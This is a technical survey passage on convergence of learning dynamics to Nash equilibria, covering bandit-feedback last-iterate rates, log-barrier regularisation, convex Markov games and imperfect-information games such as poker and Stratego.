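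A small extension of an easy class of games can make equilibria hard to find. Equilibria are easy to find in two-player zero-sum games, and for games with identical interests Cen and colleagues guarantee convergence in a number of steps polynomial in 1/ε. *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (2026) combines the two classes by studying games between two teams of two, where teammates share a payoff and the teams have opposite interests. Finding an ε-Nash equilibrium in these games is PPAD-complete for polynomially small ε, even if the payoffs are sums of interactions between pairs of players.

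## Learning from sampled payoffs

The convergence rates so far assume that each player knows the exact expected payoff of every action. In many repeated games, a player draws one action from its mixed strategy each round and sees only the payoff it receives. It doesn't see the opponent's action or what its other actions would have earned. This is called bandit feedback. In two-player zero-sum games, independent learners still reach equilibrium with bandit feedback, but the number of rounds grows like 1/ε⁴, compared with roughly 1/ε for the best methods with exact gradients.

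### Exploration makes the current strategy worse

A player can estimate its whole gradient from one payoff by dividing the payoff by the probability of the action it played and setting all other entries to zero. If an action has a payoff of 1 and the player chooses it with probability 0.01, the estimate for that action is 100 in one round out of a hundred and 0 in the rest. The estimate is correct on average, but its variance is 99 and grows as the action becomes rarer. To learn an action's payoff, a player has to keep playing it, which makes the player's current strategy exploitable if the action is bad.

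This has little effect on average strategies, because a few bad rounds hardly change an average. Standard bandit algorithms have regret of order √t, so the NashConv of the average strategies falls as t^(−1/2), which is the best possible rate. A guarantee for the last iterate, however, must hold in every round, including those in which a player would like to explore.

A single player facing a fixed environment can still achieve t^(−1/2) in every round by dropping actions once they are clearly bad and exploring only the others. Hait, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games...*, explain why this method fails in games. To find out how exploitable a pair of actions is, the players must try other pairs, which may be much worse. If they drop those pairs early, they can never complete the comparison.

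### Three games that look alike

*The Harder Path* derives a lower bound from this conflict, using games with two actions per player. The row player loses either 1 or 0 to the column player in each round. The table gives the probability of losing 1, where s is a small number.

| | Column: first action | Column: second action |
|---|---|---|
| Row: first action | 2/3 − s | 1/3 + s |
| Row: second action | 1/3 | 2/3 |

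The proof compares three games, in which s is zero, a small positive number and the negative of that number. In all three, the column player's only equilibrium strategy is an even split. The row player's equilibrium probability of the first action is 1/(2 − 6s), which is 0.588 for s = 0.05 and 0.435 for s = −0.05. When s is not zero and the row player's probability is on the opposite side of one half from its equilibrium value, NashConv is at least |s|/2.

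Suppose the column player chooses its first action with probability 1/2 + b. The row player's first action then loses with probability 1/2 + b/3 − 2bs, and its second with probability 1/2 − b/3. These probabilities depend on s only through the product 2bs. If the column player is at equilibrium, b is zero and both of the row player's actions lose with probability 1/2 in all three games. The row player can therefore learn less about its own equilibrium strategy as the column player gets closer to equilibrium.

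Detecting a shift of 2bs in a coin's probability takes about 1/(bs)² rounds. When s = 0, a column player with bias b adds at least |b|/3 to NashConv, so if NashConv falls like t^(−r), |b| can be at most of order t^(−r). Over T rounds, the row player's information about s then adds up to at most order s²T^(1−2r). If s is of order T^(r−1/2), this is too little to tell the games apart, so the row player may well be on the wrong side, with a NashConv of order T^(r−1/2). The assumed rate T^(−r) can't be smaller than that, so r is at most 1/4.

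The root mean square of NashConv can fall no faster than t^(−1/4). The limit for its expected value is t^(−1/3), because rare but very bad rounds raise the expected value less than they raise the root mean square. Players who share a random seed can attain this faster rate by exploring together in a fraction t^(−1/3) of rounds and playing their best estimate in the others. Hait and colleagues give t^(−1/4) as the optimal rate for guarantees that hold with high probability.

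The bound covers learners with memory and unlimited computing power. Its proof assumes that neither player observes the column player's sampled actions. *The Harder Path* considers this assumption reasonable because the column player's equilibrium strategy is the same in all the games. The constant is only 1/236, so the theorem rules out only NashConv values below about 0.004. It shows how the required number of rounds grows as the target NashConv shrinks, but not how many rounds a target of 0.01 needs.

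The next table shows how much the exponent matters. It ignores constants, logarithms and the number of actions.

| Rate | Where it applies | Rounds for ε = 0.1 | Rounds for ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| t^(−1/2) | Average strategies | 100 | 10,000 |
| t^(−1/3) | Last iterate, expected value | 1,000 | 1 million |
| t^(−1/4) | Last iterate, high probability | 10,000 | 100 million |
| t^(−1/8) | Last iterate, first entropy-based method | 100 million | 10¹⁶ |

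### If players see each other's actions

A row player who saw the column player's actions could learn s at the ordinary rate by counting its losses in rounds where both chose their first action, even against an opponent exactly at equilibrium. Hait and colleagues proved that the last iterate can then converge at a rate of d²t^(−1/2), up to logarithms, where d is the number of actions per player. In their algorithm, each player estimates the entire payoff matrix, solves a regularised version of the estimated game, and plays the resulting strategy for twice as long as the previous one. Zhang (2026), in *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions*, improved the rate to √(d/t), which is optimal up to logarithms.

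Hait and colleagues compared their method with five others in two security games, one with 61 and 21 actions and the other with 39 and 35. Four of the five ignore the opponent's actions. Over 10 million rounds, Hait and colleagues' method had the lowest NashConv. For most of the methods, the measured rate was close to the predicted one. But players who reconstruct the whole game are not independent learners in the sense used here.

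### How fast to lower the temperature

For independent learners, the temperature now has to balance three effects. Let D be the squared length of the regularised projected gradient. With step size η, one round changes it roughly as follows:

D → (1 − 2ητ)D + Cη².

The first term is the stabilising effect of the bonus. The second comes from noise, since a random error in the gradient moves the strategies by an amount proportional to η. D settles near Cη/(2τ), so the projected gradient has length of order √(η/τ). The bonus adds a bias of order τ to exploitability. The players also need time to move away from their starting point, so ητ must be at least about 1/t after t rounds.

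Making the noise equal to the bias gives η = τ³. Combined with ητ = 1/t, this gives

τ = t^(−1/4), η = t^(−3/4).

After 10,000 rounds, the temperature is 0.1 and the step size is 0.001. After 100 million rounds, they are 0.01 and 0.000001. Lowering the temperature faster would make the bonus too weak to control the noise, and lowering it more slowly would leave unnecessary bias.

This simplifies an argument by Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues (2026) in *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier*. They point out that the argument assumes bounded noise, but the noise in the estimates above is unbounded because dividing by a small probability can produce arbitrarily large values.

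### Why entropy fell short

Cai, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Uncoupled and Convergent Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback*, gave the first last-iterate rate for this setting. They used entropy with a temperature of t^(−1/8) and a step size of t^(−5/8). To limit the noise, they added t^(−3/8) to the probability by which they divide each payoff, which makes the estimates too low for rare actions. If an action has probability 0.01 and the added term is also 0.01, the average estimate is half the true payoff. NashConv falls as t^(−1/8) with high probability and as t^(−1/6) in expectation. Cai, Luo and colleagues later reached t^(−1/5) with their method of playing running averages.

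*The Harder Path* achieves a rate of t^(−1/4) with entropy and unbiased estimates, but only for the root mean square, and the players must fix the temperature in advance for a planned number of rounds T. For two actions each and payoffs between 0 and 1, its guarantee at round T is about 7.1 T^(−1/4). Guaranteeing a NashConv of 0.1 then takes 25 million rounds at a temperature of 0.024, and 0.01 takes 250 billion at 0.0024. With exact gradients, 410 and 6,600 steps were enough, even with a payoff range twice as wide. The temperature still determines the speed, but the required time grows like 1/τ⁴, so lowering the temperature adds far more time than it did with exact gradients.

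Well before round T, the guarantee is weaker than t^(−1/4). Restarting with ever longer plans fixes this, but the players then need a shared random seed to coordinate when they switch from the old strategies to the new ones. They could instead lower the temperature continuously, but the researchers couldn't prove that this converges with an entropy bonus. The difficulty arises when an equilibrium strategy gives some action probability zero, because the regularised equilibrium can then approach it too slowly.

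### What the log-barrier changes

Fiegel and colleagues solved the problem by replacing entropy with the log-barrier, the sum of the logarithms of a player's action probabilities. The bonus is then τ Σ ln xₖₐ, and its gradient entry for action a is τ/xₖₐ, which pushes very small probabilities up much harder than entropy does. For an action with probability 0.0001, the entry is 10,000τ, compared with 8.2τ for entropy.

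At the regularised equilibrium, rₖₐ + τ/xₖₐ is the same for every action. An action that earns d less than the best one, with d much larger than τ, has a probability of about τ/d. Under entropy its probability would be exponentially small. Multiplying the equilibrium condition by the probabilities and adding up gives the exact exploitability,

εₖ = τ(mₖ − 1/pₖ),

where pₖ is the probability of the best action. This can approach τ(mₖ − 1), so the bias can grow in proportion to the number of actions instead of its logarithm. In the prisoner's dilemma at τ = 0.1, each player cooperates with probability 0.09, compared with 0.000045 under entropy, and the exploitability is also 0.09.

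In return, the log barrier makes the noise manageable. Suppose that η = 0.001 and a player loses 1 on an action that has probability 0.0001. The estimated loss is 10,000, so a single draw makes the multiplicative update lower the logarithm of the action's probability by 10. This divides the probability by about 22,000, before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. The log-barrier update raises the reciprocal of the probability from 10,000 to 10,010, a change of 0.1 per cent. The relative change is at most about η, however rare the action is. With entropy, the corresponding measure of noise is bounded only on average.

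The proof tracks a certificate instead of the distance to equilibrium. To compute it, subtract a constant from every entry of the regularised gradient, multiply each entry by its action's probability, and take the length of the resulting vector, choosing the constant that minimises this length. If the length is at most τ, each action's expected loss, measured from a common baseline, lies between 0 and 2τ/xₖₐ. Weighting by the probabilities, the player's average loss is at most 2τmₖ above the baseline. No other strategy can get below the baseline, so the player can gain at most 2τmₖ by deviating.

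Fiegel and colleagues show that, with high probability, the length stays below τ in every round while τ falls like t^(−1/4), up to a logarithmic factor. NashConv falls at the same rate, and the players don't need to fix the number of rounds in advance or share a random seed. Fiegel and colleagues leave open whether another regulariser could do the same.

Their paper doesn't compute the constants. Zhang worked through the proof and found a bound of order d²t^(−1/4), so reaching accuracy ε takes on the order of d⁸/ε⁴ rounds. The method with the slower rate of t^(−1/5) needs on the order of d/ε⁵ rounds. With ten actions per player (d = 10), and ignoring constants, the log-barrier method has the better guarantee only when ε is below 10⁻⁷.

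### Phases instead of a falling temperature

*Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with Õ(T^(−1/4)) Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems* (Maiti, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same exponent without lowering a temperature. The players choose points from convex sets, such as amounts of a resource, and the payoff is linear in each player's choice. Play proceeds in phases, and in phase j each player stays close to the average of the strategies its learning algorithm has produced so far. In about half the rounds it plays this average exactly, and in the others it moves a fraction 1/j² of the way towards a randomly chosen test point. It compares the payoffs from the two kinds of rounds to estimate what the test points would earn.

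As in the running-average method of Cai, Luo and colleagues, the player has to multiply its estimates by about j to recover the payoffs that its learning algorithm needs. This also multiplies the errors. To limit them, phase j lasts about j³ rounds, times a logarithm. The first J phases therefore take about J⁴/4 rounds, and since NashConv falls like 1/J, it falls like t^(−1/4) in the number of rounds t. Phase 100 lasts more than a million rounds, during which the average doesn't change.

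The result has the same exponent as the lower bound but doesn't strictly match it, because the feedback differs. These players observe the payoff of the exact points they chose, while players with ordinary bandit feedback see only the payoff of an action drawn at random from a mixed strategy. Maiti and colleagues call the two kinds of feedback fundamentally different, and the best possible rate for the kind they study is still unknown.

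### Games with several states

In a Markov game, the players must also estimate the value of later states while their strategies are changing. Cai, Wei and colleagues obtained a convergence rate of just under t^(−1/9) for zero-sum Markov games. In October 2026, Zhang, in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback*, improved it to t^(−1/4) with a log-barrier. The players lower the barrier's temperature only after visiting every state, and more slowly while their estimates of the states' values lag behind the payoffs they observe. As before, the number of rounds of visits needed to reach temperature τ grows like 1/τ⁴.

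The theorem requires that, whatever the players do, the expected time to reach any state from any other is at most some number L. The bound on NashConv is then of order

(A + B)(L + 1)^(1/4) / ((1 − γ)^(9/4) t^(1/4)),

where A and B are the players' numbers of actions and γ is the discount factor. Solving for t gives a factor of 1/(1 − γ)⁹, which is a billion for γ = 0.9.

A one-shot game is the special case with a single state and γ = 0. When each player has d actions, the bound for this case is of order d·t^(−1/4), which improves on the d²t^(−1/4) bound for the original log-barrier method. With ten actions, and again ignoring constants, this bound is better than the t^(−1/5) method's guarantee once ε is below about 0.001.

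## Convex Markov games: a certificate without a convergence proof

In an ordinary Markov game, a player's payoff is a discounted sum of rewards for individual steps. No fixed reward per step can express a robot's goal of visiting every part of a building equally often, or of keeping a risky action below a tenth of its moves. In *Convex Markov Games*, Gemp and colleagues defined a class of games that covers such goals. The projected-gradient bound holds for this class with almost no change, but the convergence proofs for independent learners so far cover only two-player zero-sum games and potential games.

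### Payoffs that depend on visit frequencies

A player's occupancy measure μₖ(s, a) is the share of steps in which the game is in state s and player k takes action a. Later steps count for less, by a factor of γ per step:

μₖ(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(state s and action a at step t).

In a convex Markov game, each player's payoff is a concave function of its own occupancy measure. This measure gives the discounted share of time the player spends on each state-action pair, with a factor of 1 − γ so that the shares add up to one. If the payoff function is linear, the game is an ordinary Markov game, and if there is also only one state, it is an ordinary one-shot game. The class therefore includes cyclic matching pennies, where learners spiral away from equilibrium at low temperatures.

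Concave payoffs also rule out the standard method of calculating a state's value from the values of the states that follow it. The method works in an ordinary Markov game, but with a concave payoff, the value of one more visit to a state depends on how often the player already visits it.

Fast methods for ordinary Markov games rely on it. *Symmetric Policy Optimization for Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Li, 2026) solves a regularised one-shot game in every state, lowers the temperature, and repeats this on the order of log(1/ε)/(1 − γ)² times. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games* sets τ in proportion to the target ε. With N players and H steps, the last iterate is an ε-Nash equilibrium after about N²H³/ε updates, up to logarithmic factors. The players in this second method aren't independent, because they know the whole model and reveal their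 policies to each other.

### Feasible sets that depend on the other players

One of Gemp and colleagues' test games has two players, two states and two actions, "move" and "stay". The game changes state only if both players choose to move. Both states are equally likely at the start, and γ is 0.95. If the other player never chooses to move, a player spends half its time in each state, whatever it does. If the other player always chooses to move, the player can spend anything from 2.5 to 97.5 per cent of its time in the first state.

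In general, the time a player spends in a state must equal the contribution from starting there plus the contribution from arriving there:

Σₐ μₖ(s′, a) = (1 − γ) μ₀(s′) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) μₖ(s, a),

where μ₀(s′) is the probability of starting in s′ and the second sum runs over all states s and actions a. The transition probability P averages over the other players' actions, so the constraint changes whenever they change their policies. This doesn't happen in *Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains* (2026), where each player has its own states and transitions. Each player's feasible set is then fixed.

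While the other players' policies stay fixed, these constraints are linear, so the player's best occupancy measures form a convex set, but the corresponding policies may not. Suppose that the other player always chooses "move", and that a player's payoff is −(share − ½)², where the share is the fraction of all steps in which it chooses "move". The player can reach the optimal share of one half by always choosing "move" in the first state and choosing it 32.8 per cent of the time in the second, or the reverse. Averaging these two policies gives one that chooses "move" 66.4 per cent of the time in each state, which is too often. Averaging their occupancy measures instead keeps the share at one half.

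The usual proof that Markov games have equilibria requires convex sets of best responses, so Gemp and colleagues used a more general topological argument. They proved that an equilibrium exists in which no player randomises between policies.

### The bound and its projection matrix

The regularised payoff adds τ times the entropy of the player's occupancy measure. This rewards a player for spreading its time over the states as well as for mixing its actions. If |S| is the number of states, |Aₖ| the number of player k's actions, and wₖ the gradient of the regularised payoff with respect to player k's occupancy measure, then

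εₖ ≤ τ ln(|S||Aₖ|) + √2 ‖Πwₖ‖.

The proof is the one for one-shot games, since the payoff is concave, occupancy measures are probability distributions, and the constraints are linear. Only the projection Π is new. Write the constraints as Fμₖ = (1 − γ)μ₀, where the matrix F has one row per state. The projection matrix is

Π = I − Fᵀ(FFᵀ)⁻¹F,

which removes the part of the gradient that no feasible change can follow. With a single state, F is one row of equal entries, and Π subtracts the average as before. Gemp and colleagues prove that the rows of F are always linearly independent, so the inverse exists.

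In the two-state game, Π subtracts the average within each state, because subtracting the overall average is not enough. Suppose the other player never moves, and a player earns 1 per step in the first state and 0 in the second. With two actions in each state, the gradient is (1, 1, 0, 0). Subtracting the overall average leaves a vector of length 1 and a bound of 1.41, although the player can't change its payoff. Subtracting the average within each state leaves zero, which is the player's true possible gain.

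The entropy term grows slowly with the size of the game. With a million states and ten actions, it is only about 16τ. But payoffs are now averages per step, so at γ = 0.99 a gain of 0.01 per step equals a gain of 1 in total discounted payoff.

A player who knows its own payoff function could in principle compute its part of the bound. It would need to know how its actions change the state while the other players' policies stay fixed, which it can estimate from experience. But Π contains a matrix inverse, so errors in the estimated transitions don't average out. Two independent samples gave an unbiased estimate in one-shot games because Π is fixed in those games.

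### Minimising the projected gradient

As in one-shot games, Gemp and colleagues minimise L, the sum of the squared lengths ‖Πwₖ‖² over the players. Their algorithm represents each policy by softmax scores. At each step it computes the occupancy measures, the players' gradients and the projections, differentiates L through the whole calculation, and adjusts the scores with Adam, a standard optimiser. The temperature falls as the algorithm runs, and in the repeated games described below it falls by a factor of ten every 1,000 steps, to a minimum of 0.01.

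They state that their approach is centralised and assumes known transition probabilities. The algorithm also has no convergence guarantee. L isn't convex in the policies, so the search can stop at a local minimum where some player still has much to gain by changing policy. L would then remain positive, so the bound wouldn't certify the result as an equilibrium.

Lowering the temperature step by step is also harder to justify than in one-shot games, where the starting point is easy to find because all players mix evenly at very high temperatures. In a convex Markov game, the players would have to maximise the entropy of their occupancy measures, and the set of measures they can reach together is not convex.

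The two-state game shows this too. If both players always stay in the first state and always try to leave the second, they spend 97.5 per cent of their time in the first. If both always stay put, they spend 50 per cent there. Halfway between these occupancy measures, they would spend 74 per cent of their time in the first state, and each would try to leave the second 4.8 per cent of the time they were in it. But two players who do this independently try to leave together only 0.2 per cent of that time, which puts them in the first state 52 per cent of the time, so they cannot produce the halfway occupancy measure.

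### What the algorithm and the independent learners found

In the largest test, two agents on a grid had to pass through a one-person doorway to reach a joint goal worth 100 to each. After up to a million steps of training, each agent's payoff was 24.5 and exploitability was 1.7, or about 7 per cent of the payoff.

Gemp and colleagues also tested three repeated games, in which the state is the players' previous actions and γ is 0.99. They compared their algorithm with independent gradient learners that updated simultaneously or in turn (round-robin). They also compared it with sgamesolver, a program that follows an equilibrium from high to low temperature. In the public goods game, three players decide whether to pay into a pool that grows by 30 per cent and is then shared equally. In the bar game, each of three players earns 1 for staying home, 2 for going to the bar if fewer than three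 go, and 0 if all three go.

| Game | Projected-gradient loss | Round-robin learners | sgamesolver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Cooperation depends on the last round | Always defect | Always defect |
| Public goods | Contributions depend on the last round | Never contribute | Never contribute |
| Bar | Everyone goes with probability 0.707 | One always goes, the other two alternate | Everyone goes with probability 0.707 |

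The round-robin learners and the centralised algorithm reached the lowest exploitability. The simultaneous learners, whom Gemp and colleagues judged by their running average policy, converged more slowly than the round-robin learners. In the public goods game they too ended with no contributions. A fourth method, which minimised exploitability directly, crashed in every game because of numerical instability.

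Independent learners who take turns can therefore do well without the loss, at least in games with no more than eight states and two actions per player. Which method finds the better equilibrium depends on the game. In the prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, each player earns 0.47 a round under the centralised algorithm's policy, compared with 0.33 for mutual defection. Gemp and colleagues attribute this to the entropy bonus, which at first makes the players visit every state, including mutual cooperation. In the bar game, everyone does better in the round-robin equilibrium. The player who always goes earns 2 a night and the other two average about 1.5, while everyone earns 1 in the symmetric equilibrium.

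#### Staying close to human play

For the prisoner's dilemma, Gemp and colleagues also replaced the entropy bonus with a penalty for deviating from the occupancy measure of human players in a laboratory experiment, and then lowered the penalty's weight. The table gives the probability of cooperating after each outcome of the previous round.

| Previous round | Entropy bonus | Human players | Penalty for leaving human play |
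|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Only the other defected | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| Only this player defected | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Both defected | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Payoff per round | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.48 |

The reported exploitability is 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ for the policy learned with the penalty and 0.47 for the human policy. The human policy is more exploitable because a player gains by cooperating more against it. Always cooperating earns 0.51 a round against the human policy, and always defecting earns 0.44. Against the learned policy, they earn almost the same, about 0.49 and 0.47.

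However, 0.47 can't be a gain per round on this payoff scale, because the best reply to the human policy in the table is to always cooperate, and that earns only about 0.05 more per round than the human policy earns against itself.

With four states, two actions and an entropy bonus at τ = 0.01, the first term of the bound alone is 0.021, so the bound could not have certified an exploitability as low as 1.4 × 10⁻⁴. Gemp and colleagues instead calculated exploitability by solving each player's best-response problem, which made their runs about ten times longer.

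#### Fairness and safety

In the fairness test, two players choose between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert, and each has a different favourite. A player earns 3 if both attend that player's favourite, 2 if both attend the other concert, and nothing if they go to different concerts. Both players also lose the squared difference between how often they attend Bach together and how often they attend Stravinsky together. In all ten runs, each player chose their own favourite 60 per cent of the time, and exploitability was at most 2.5 × 10⁻⁵.

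This equilibrium, the mixed equilibrium of the one-shot game, is fair but wasteful. The players meet only 48 per cent of the time and earn 1.2 each. If they alternated between the concerts, they would earn about 2.5 each and attend both almost equally often.

In the safety test, two warehouse robots collect packages at a shared pickup point, where moving fast is dangerous if both are there. A penalty applies if a robot moves fast while both are there in more than 10 per cent of all steps. Without the penalty, when both robots were at the pickup point, they chose to move fast 69 per cent of the time, and exploitability was at most 0.001. With the penalty, they did so 42 per cent of the time, and exploitability was at most 0.034.

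### Independent learners in zero-sum games

Kalogiannis, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Zero-Sum Convex Markov Games*, proved that independent policy-gradient learners can reach an approximate Nash equilibrium in games between two players with opposite interests. They assume that every state has a positive chance of being the starting state, which guarantees gradient domination.

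They regularise one player's objective with a penalty of (c/2)‖μ‖² instead of entropy, where μ is that player's occupancy measure and the weight c acts as the temperature. Like the entropy bonus, the penalty favours spreading visits evenly. But the proof requires the regulariser's gradient to change at a bounded rate, which holds for this penalty but not for entropy when probabilities are close to zero.

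The penalty stops the player's best response from changing abruptly. In matching pennies without a penalty, Even's best response switches from always heads to always tails as soon as Odd's probability of heads falls below one half. With the penalty, each opposing policy has only one best response, and a small change in that policy changes the best response only slightly.

In the nested version of the algorithm, the penalised player takes many gradient steps while the other waits, so it gets close to its best response. The other player then takes one step against this nearly optimal reply. This step reduces the most that player can lose, and the players no longer cycle. In the alternating version, the players take one step each in turn, with a much smaller step size for one of them. Both versions allow noisy gradients estimated from sampled play.

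The penalty makes it harder to keep learning independent. A player's occupancy measure also depends on the opponent's policy, so the opponent would need to know the penalised player's policy to compute how the penalty affects its own gradient. Kalogiannis and colleagues let the opponent ignore this effect. The resulting error is proportional to c, which is of order ε.

The nested version needs on the order of ε^(−11/2) iterations, and the alternating version on the order of ε^(−6). Cutting the target ε from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies these bounds by about 316,000 and one million, respectively. For the predictive update in one-shot zero-sum games, the factor is about ten, up to logarithms. The bounds also grow polynomially with the numbers of states and actions, 1/(1 − γ), and the inverse of the smallest starting probability, so the regularisation weight alone doesn't determine the speed. If both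 players' payoffs are already strongly concave in their occupancy measures, the number of iterations grows only as log(1/ε).

The slower guarantees apply to the best iterate, so the players also need a way to tell which of their policies was the least exploitable. In the strongly concave case, the alternating version's guarantee applies to the expected result at the last iterate.

Kalogiannis and colleagues tested both versions on repeated rock-paper-scissors with a fourth action that is worse than all the others. For each setting, they averaged 100 runs from random starting policies. Exploitability fell to a small positive level and stayed there, because the penalty shifts the equilibrium. The weight c produced a clear trade-off between convergence speed and the remaining exploitability. In the nested version, exploitability fell more steadily with 100 inner steps than with 10.

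### Shared interests and coupled payoffs

Barakat and colleagues extended the class in 2026 to payoffs that are jointly concave in all the players' occupancy measures. A team of robots can then receive a payoff for covering an area together, even if no single robot covers it all. Gradient domination still holds and gives a shorter proof that equilibria exist, but it doesn't imply that repeated gradient steps lead to an equilibrium.

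They prove convergence for potential games when the players update simultaneously and without regularisation. With exact gradients, the exploitability averaged over all steps falls to ε after order 1/ε² steps. This bound also grows with the square of the distribution mismatch coefficient C, so a coefficient of 100 multiplies it by 10,000. With sampled play, the number of samples is of order 1/ε⁴ if the players can start a simulator from any state, and 1/ε⁵ if they can only play from the usual starting states.

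These learners are independent only if each player's payoff depends solely on its own occupancy measure. Otherwise, they must exchange estimates of their occupancy measures in every round, and sometimes their policies too. In a simulation where three agents had to cover a five-by-five grid, the largest possible gain from deviating fell from 95 to 5.4 over 190 rounds of 512 episodes each.

This theorem applies mainly to games in which players have common interests. Barakat and colleagues note that when players have different payoffs, a potential usually exists only under strong restrictions, such as transitions that don't depend on anyone's actions. A Markov game can fail to be a potential game even if the one-shot game in each state is one.

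## Imperfect-information games and neural self-play

In poker and Stratego, players hide cards or pieces from each other and make many decisions in a row. Policy-gradient learners provably reach approximate equilibria in two-player zero-sum games of this kind, but the proven upper bound on the number of steps is extremely large. Neural-network agents learn much faster than this bound suggests if the temperature is neither too high nor too low.

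### Why hidden information makes games harder

Positions that a player cannot tell apart form an information set, and the player's policy assigns probabilities to the actions at each set. As in the earlier two-room example, payoffs depend on products of probabilities from successive decisions, so they are not concave in the policy. The bound of √2 times the projected gradient therefore doesn't hold for the policy's gradient.

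Hidden information also prevents players from solving the game backwards from the end, as they can in an ordinary Markov game. In poker, the right response to a bet depends on which hands the opponent would bet with, and therefore on earlier parts of the opponent's policy. Kalogiannis and Farina point out that players must weigh the benefit of using private information against the benefit of keeping it secret, which is why optimal play includes bluffing.

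A change of variables restores concavity. Let μ(s, a) be the product of the player's own action probabilities on the way to information set s, including action a there:

μ(s, a) = μ(s′, a′) × π(a | s),

where (s′, a′) is the player's previous information set and action. The expected payoff is linear in these products, which satisfy fixed linear constraints. Unlike the occupancy measures of convex Markov games, they depend only on the player's own policy. The proof of the projected-gradient bound works again, with a projection that fits the constraints and the diameter of the new strategy set in place of √2.

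But this bound saves no work, because computing the gradient in the new variables requires going through the whole game, and an exact best response then takes only one more pass through the player's information sets. Neither calculation is possible in a game the size of Stratego.

### Convergence theorems for policy gradients

Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), the standard method for solving poker games, weights an action's value by the probability that chance and the opponent make the moves leading to that decision. Values from sampled games are also weighted by the player's own probability of making the moves that lead there. Removing this extra weight means dividing by that probability, which can be tiny, so the estimates become very noisy.

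Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2024), in *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence*, avoid the division. Their learners use the sampled values as they are, and their regulariser weights each information set by the probability that play reaches it. Changing early decisions therefore also changes the weights on later ones, so the theorem requires smaller step sizes for earlier decisions. The ratio of each decision's step size to the next one's can be at most a constant times τ. If that constant were 1 and τ were 0.1, the step size for the first of six successive decisions would be at most 1/100,000 of that for the last.

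Under this condition, with step sizes proportional to 1/√T, the average divergence from the regularised equilibrium over T rounds falls as 1/√T, up to logarithmic factors. At least one round has a divergence no larger than the average, which gives best-iterate convergence. A round chosen at random also achieves the average in expectation, but the theorem doesn't cover the last round. The regularised equilibrium has an exploitability of order τ in the original game. In their experiments, Liu and colleagues ignored the condition and used the same step size everywhere. Their method still beat magnetic mirror descent in all four small test games.

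Kalogiannis and Farina proved last-iterate convergence in expectation for two-player zero-sum games in which players remember everything they have seen and done. They combine the same kind of regulariser with the forced exploration described earlier and a minimum probability for every action. Apart from complications at the edge of the strategy space, each player's regularised payoff then satisfies

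(best payoff) − (current payoff) ≤ ‖gradient‖² / (2α),

where α is proportional to τ. The players take turns, and one takes much smaller steps so that the other stays close to a best response.

The bound on the number of steps is proportional to 1/(α₁α₂²), where α₁ and α₂ are the two players' constants, and therefore to 1/τ³. When the players adjust their probabilities directly, the bound also grows as 1/γ⁹, where γ is the probability of exploring at the start of a game. Exploration itself can add up to 0.04 to exploitability when γ = 0.01 and payoffs are between 0 and 1. Reaching an exploitability of ε requires shrinking both τ and γ in proportion to ε, so the bound grows as 1/ε¹², which is a trillionfold increase when ε falls from 0.1 to 0.01.

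The power is 18 for softmax policies. For natural policy gradient, a close relative of the multiplicative update, the theorem gives a power of 11, but the formula at the end of its proof contains a power of 24. The bounds also grow exponentially with the depth of the game, though this is polynomial in the game's size if the tree branches at every level. Kalogiannis and Farina call their analysis loose in places and expect better rates. The theorems show that convergence takes polynomial time, but they don't give a usable number of steps. That number depends on several factors, including the temperature.

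### Three ways to remove the temperature's error

With a fixed temperature and a fixed uniform reference, learners stop at a regularised equilibrium. To get closer to a Nash equilibrium, they can lower the temperature, reset the reference to their current policy from time to time, or have the reference continuously follow their policy with a lag.

#### Lowering the temperature

Magnetic mirror descent shows where the temperature and the reference enter. If q lists the values of the actions at an information set and ρ is the reference, the new policy is

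πₜ₊₁ ∝ (πₜ ρ^(ητ) e^(ηq))^(1/(1+ητ)).

With a fixed reference, the only way to reduce the error is to lower the temperature τ during training. A linear schedule lowers it at a constant rate. A power-law schedule multiplies its starting value by (1 + Cp)^(−k), where p is the completed fraction of training and C and k are constants. With C = 100 and k = 1, the temperature falls to an eleventh of its starting value in the first tenth of training, compared with 90 per cent under a linear schedule. Maidment and colleagues report that a superhuman Stratego agent from 2025 used power-law schedules.

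#### Resetting the reference

Regularised Nash Dynamics (R-NaD), which Julien Perolat and colleagues developed, keeps the temperature fixed. It puts the penalty into the payoffs, as Holeček and Lisý (2026), in *NashDreamer*, explain, and preserves the zero-sum structure. When a player chooses action a and the opponent chooses b, the player's payoff becomes

r − τ ln(π(a)/ρ(a)) + τ ln(π′(b)/ρ′(b)),

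where the primes mark the opponent's policy and reference. After the players have nearly solved this game, their current policies become the new references and they start again.

This removes the error because the error depends on how far the players move from the reference. In a one-shot game, the earlier identity for the exploitability of a QRE becomes

εₖ = τ (maxₐ ln(xₖₐ/ρₖₐ) − KL(xₖ‖ρₖ)).

If the solution equals the reference, both terms are zero at any temperature. The table shows exact solutions for the two-by-two game from the first section, starting from a uniform reference.

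| Round | Exploitability at τ = 1 | Exploitability at τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.173 | 0.017 |
| 2 | 0.099 | 0.0017 |
| 3 | 0.067 | 0.0002 |
| 4 | 0.065 | 0.00002 |

With a uniform reference, an exploitability of 0.0002 would require a temperature τ of about 0.0012. At that temperature, the plain multiplicative update would need several thousand times as many steps as at τ = 0.1. A higher temperature makes each round easier to solve but requires more rounds.

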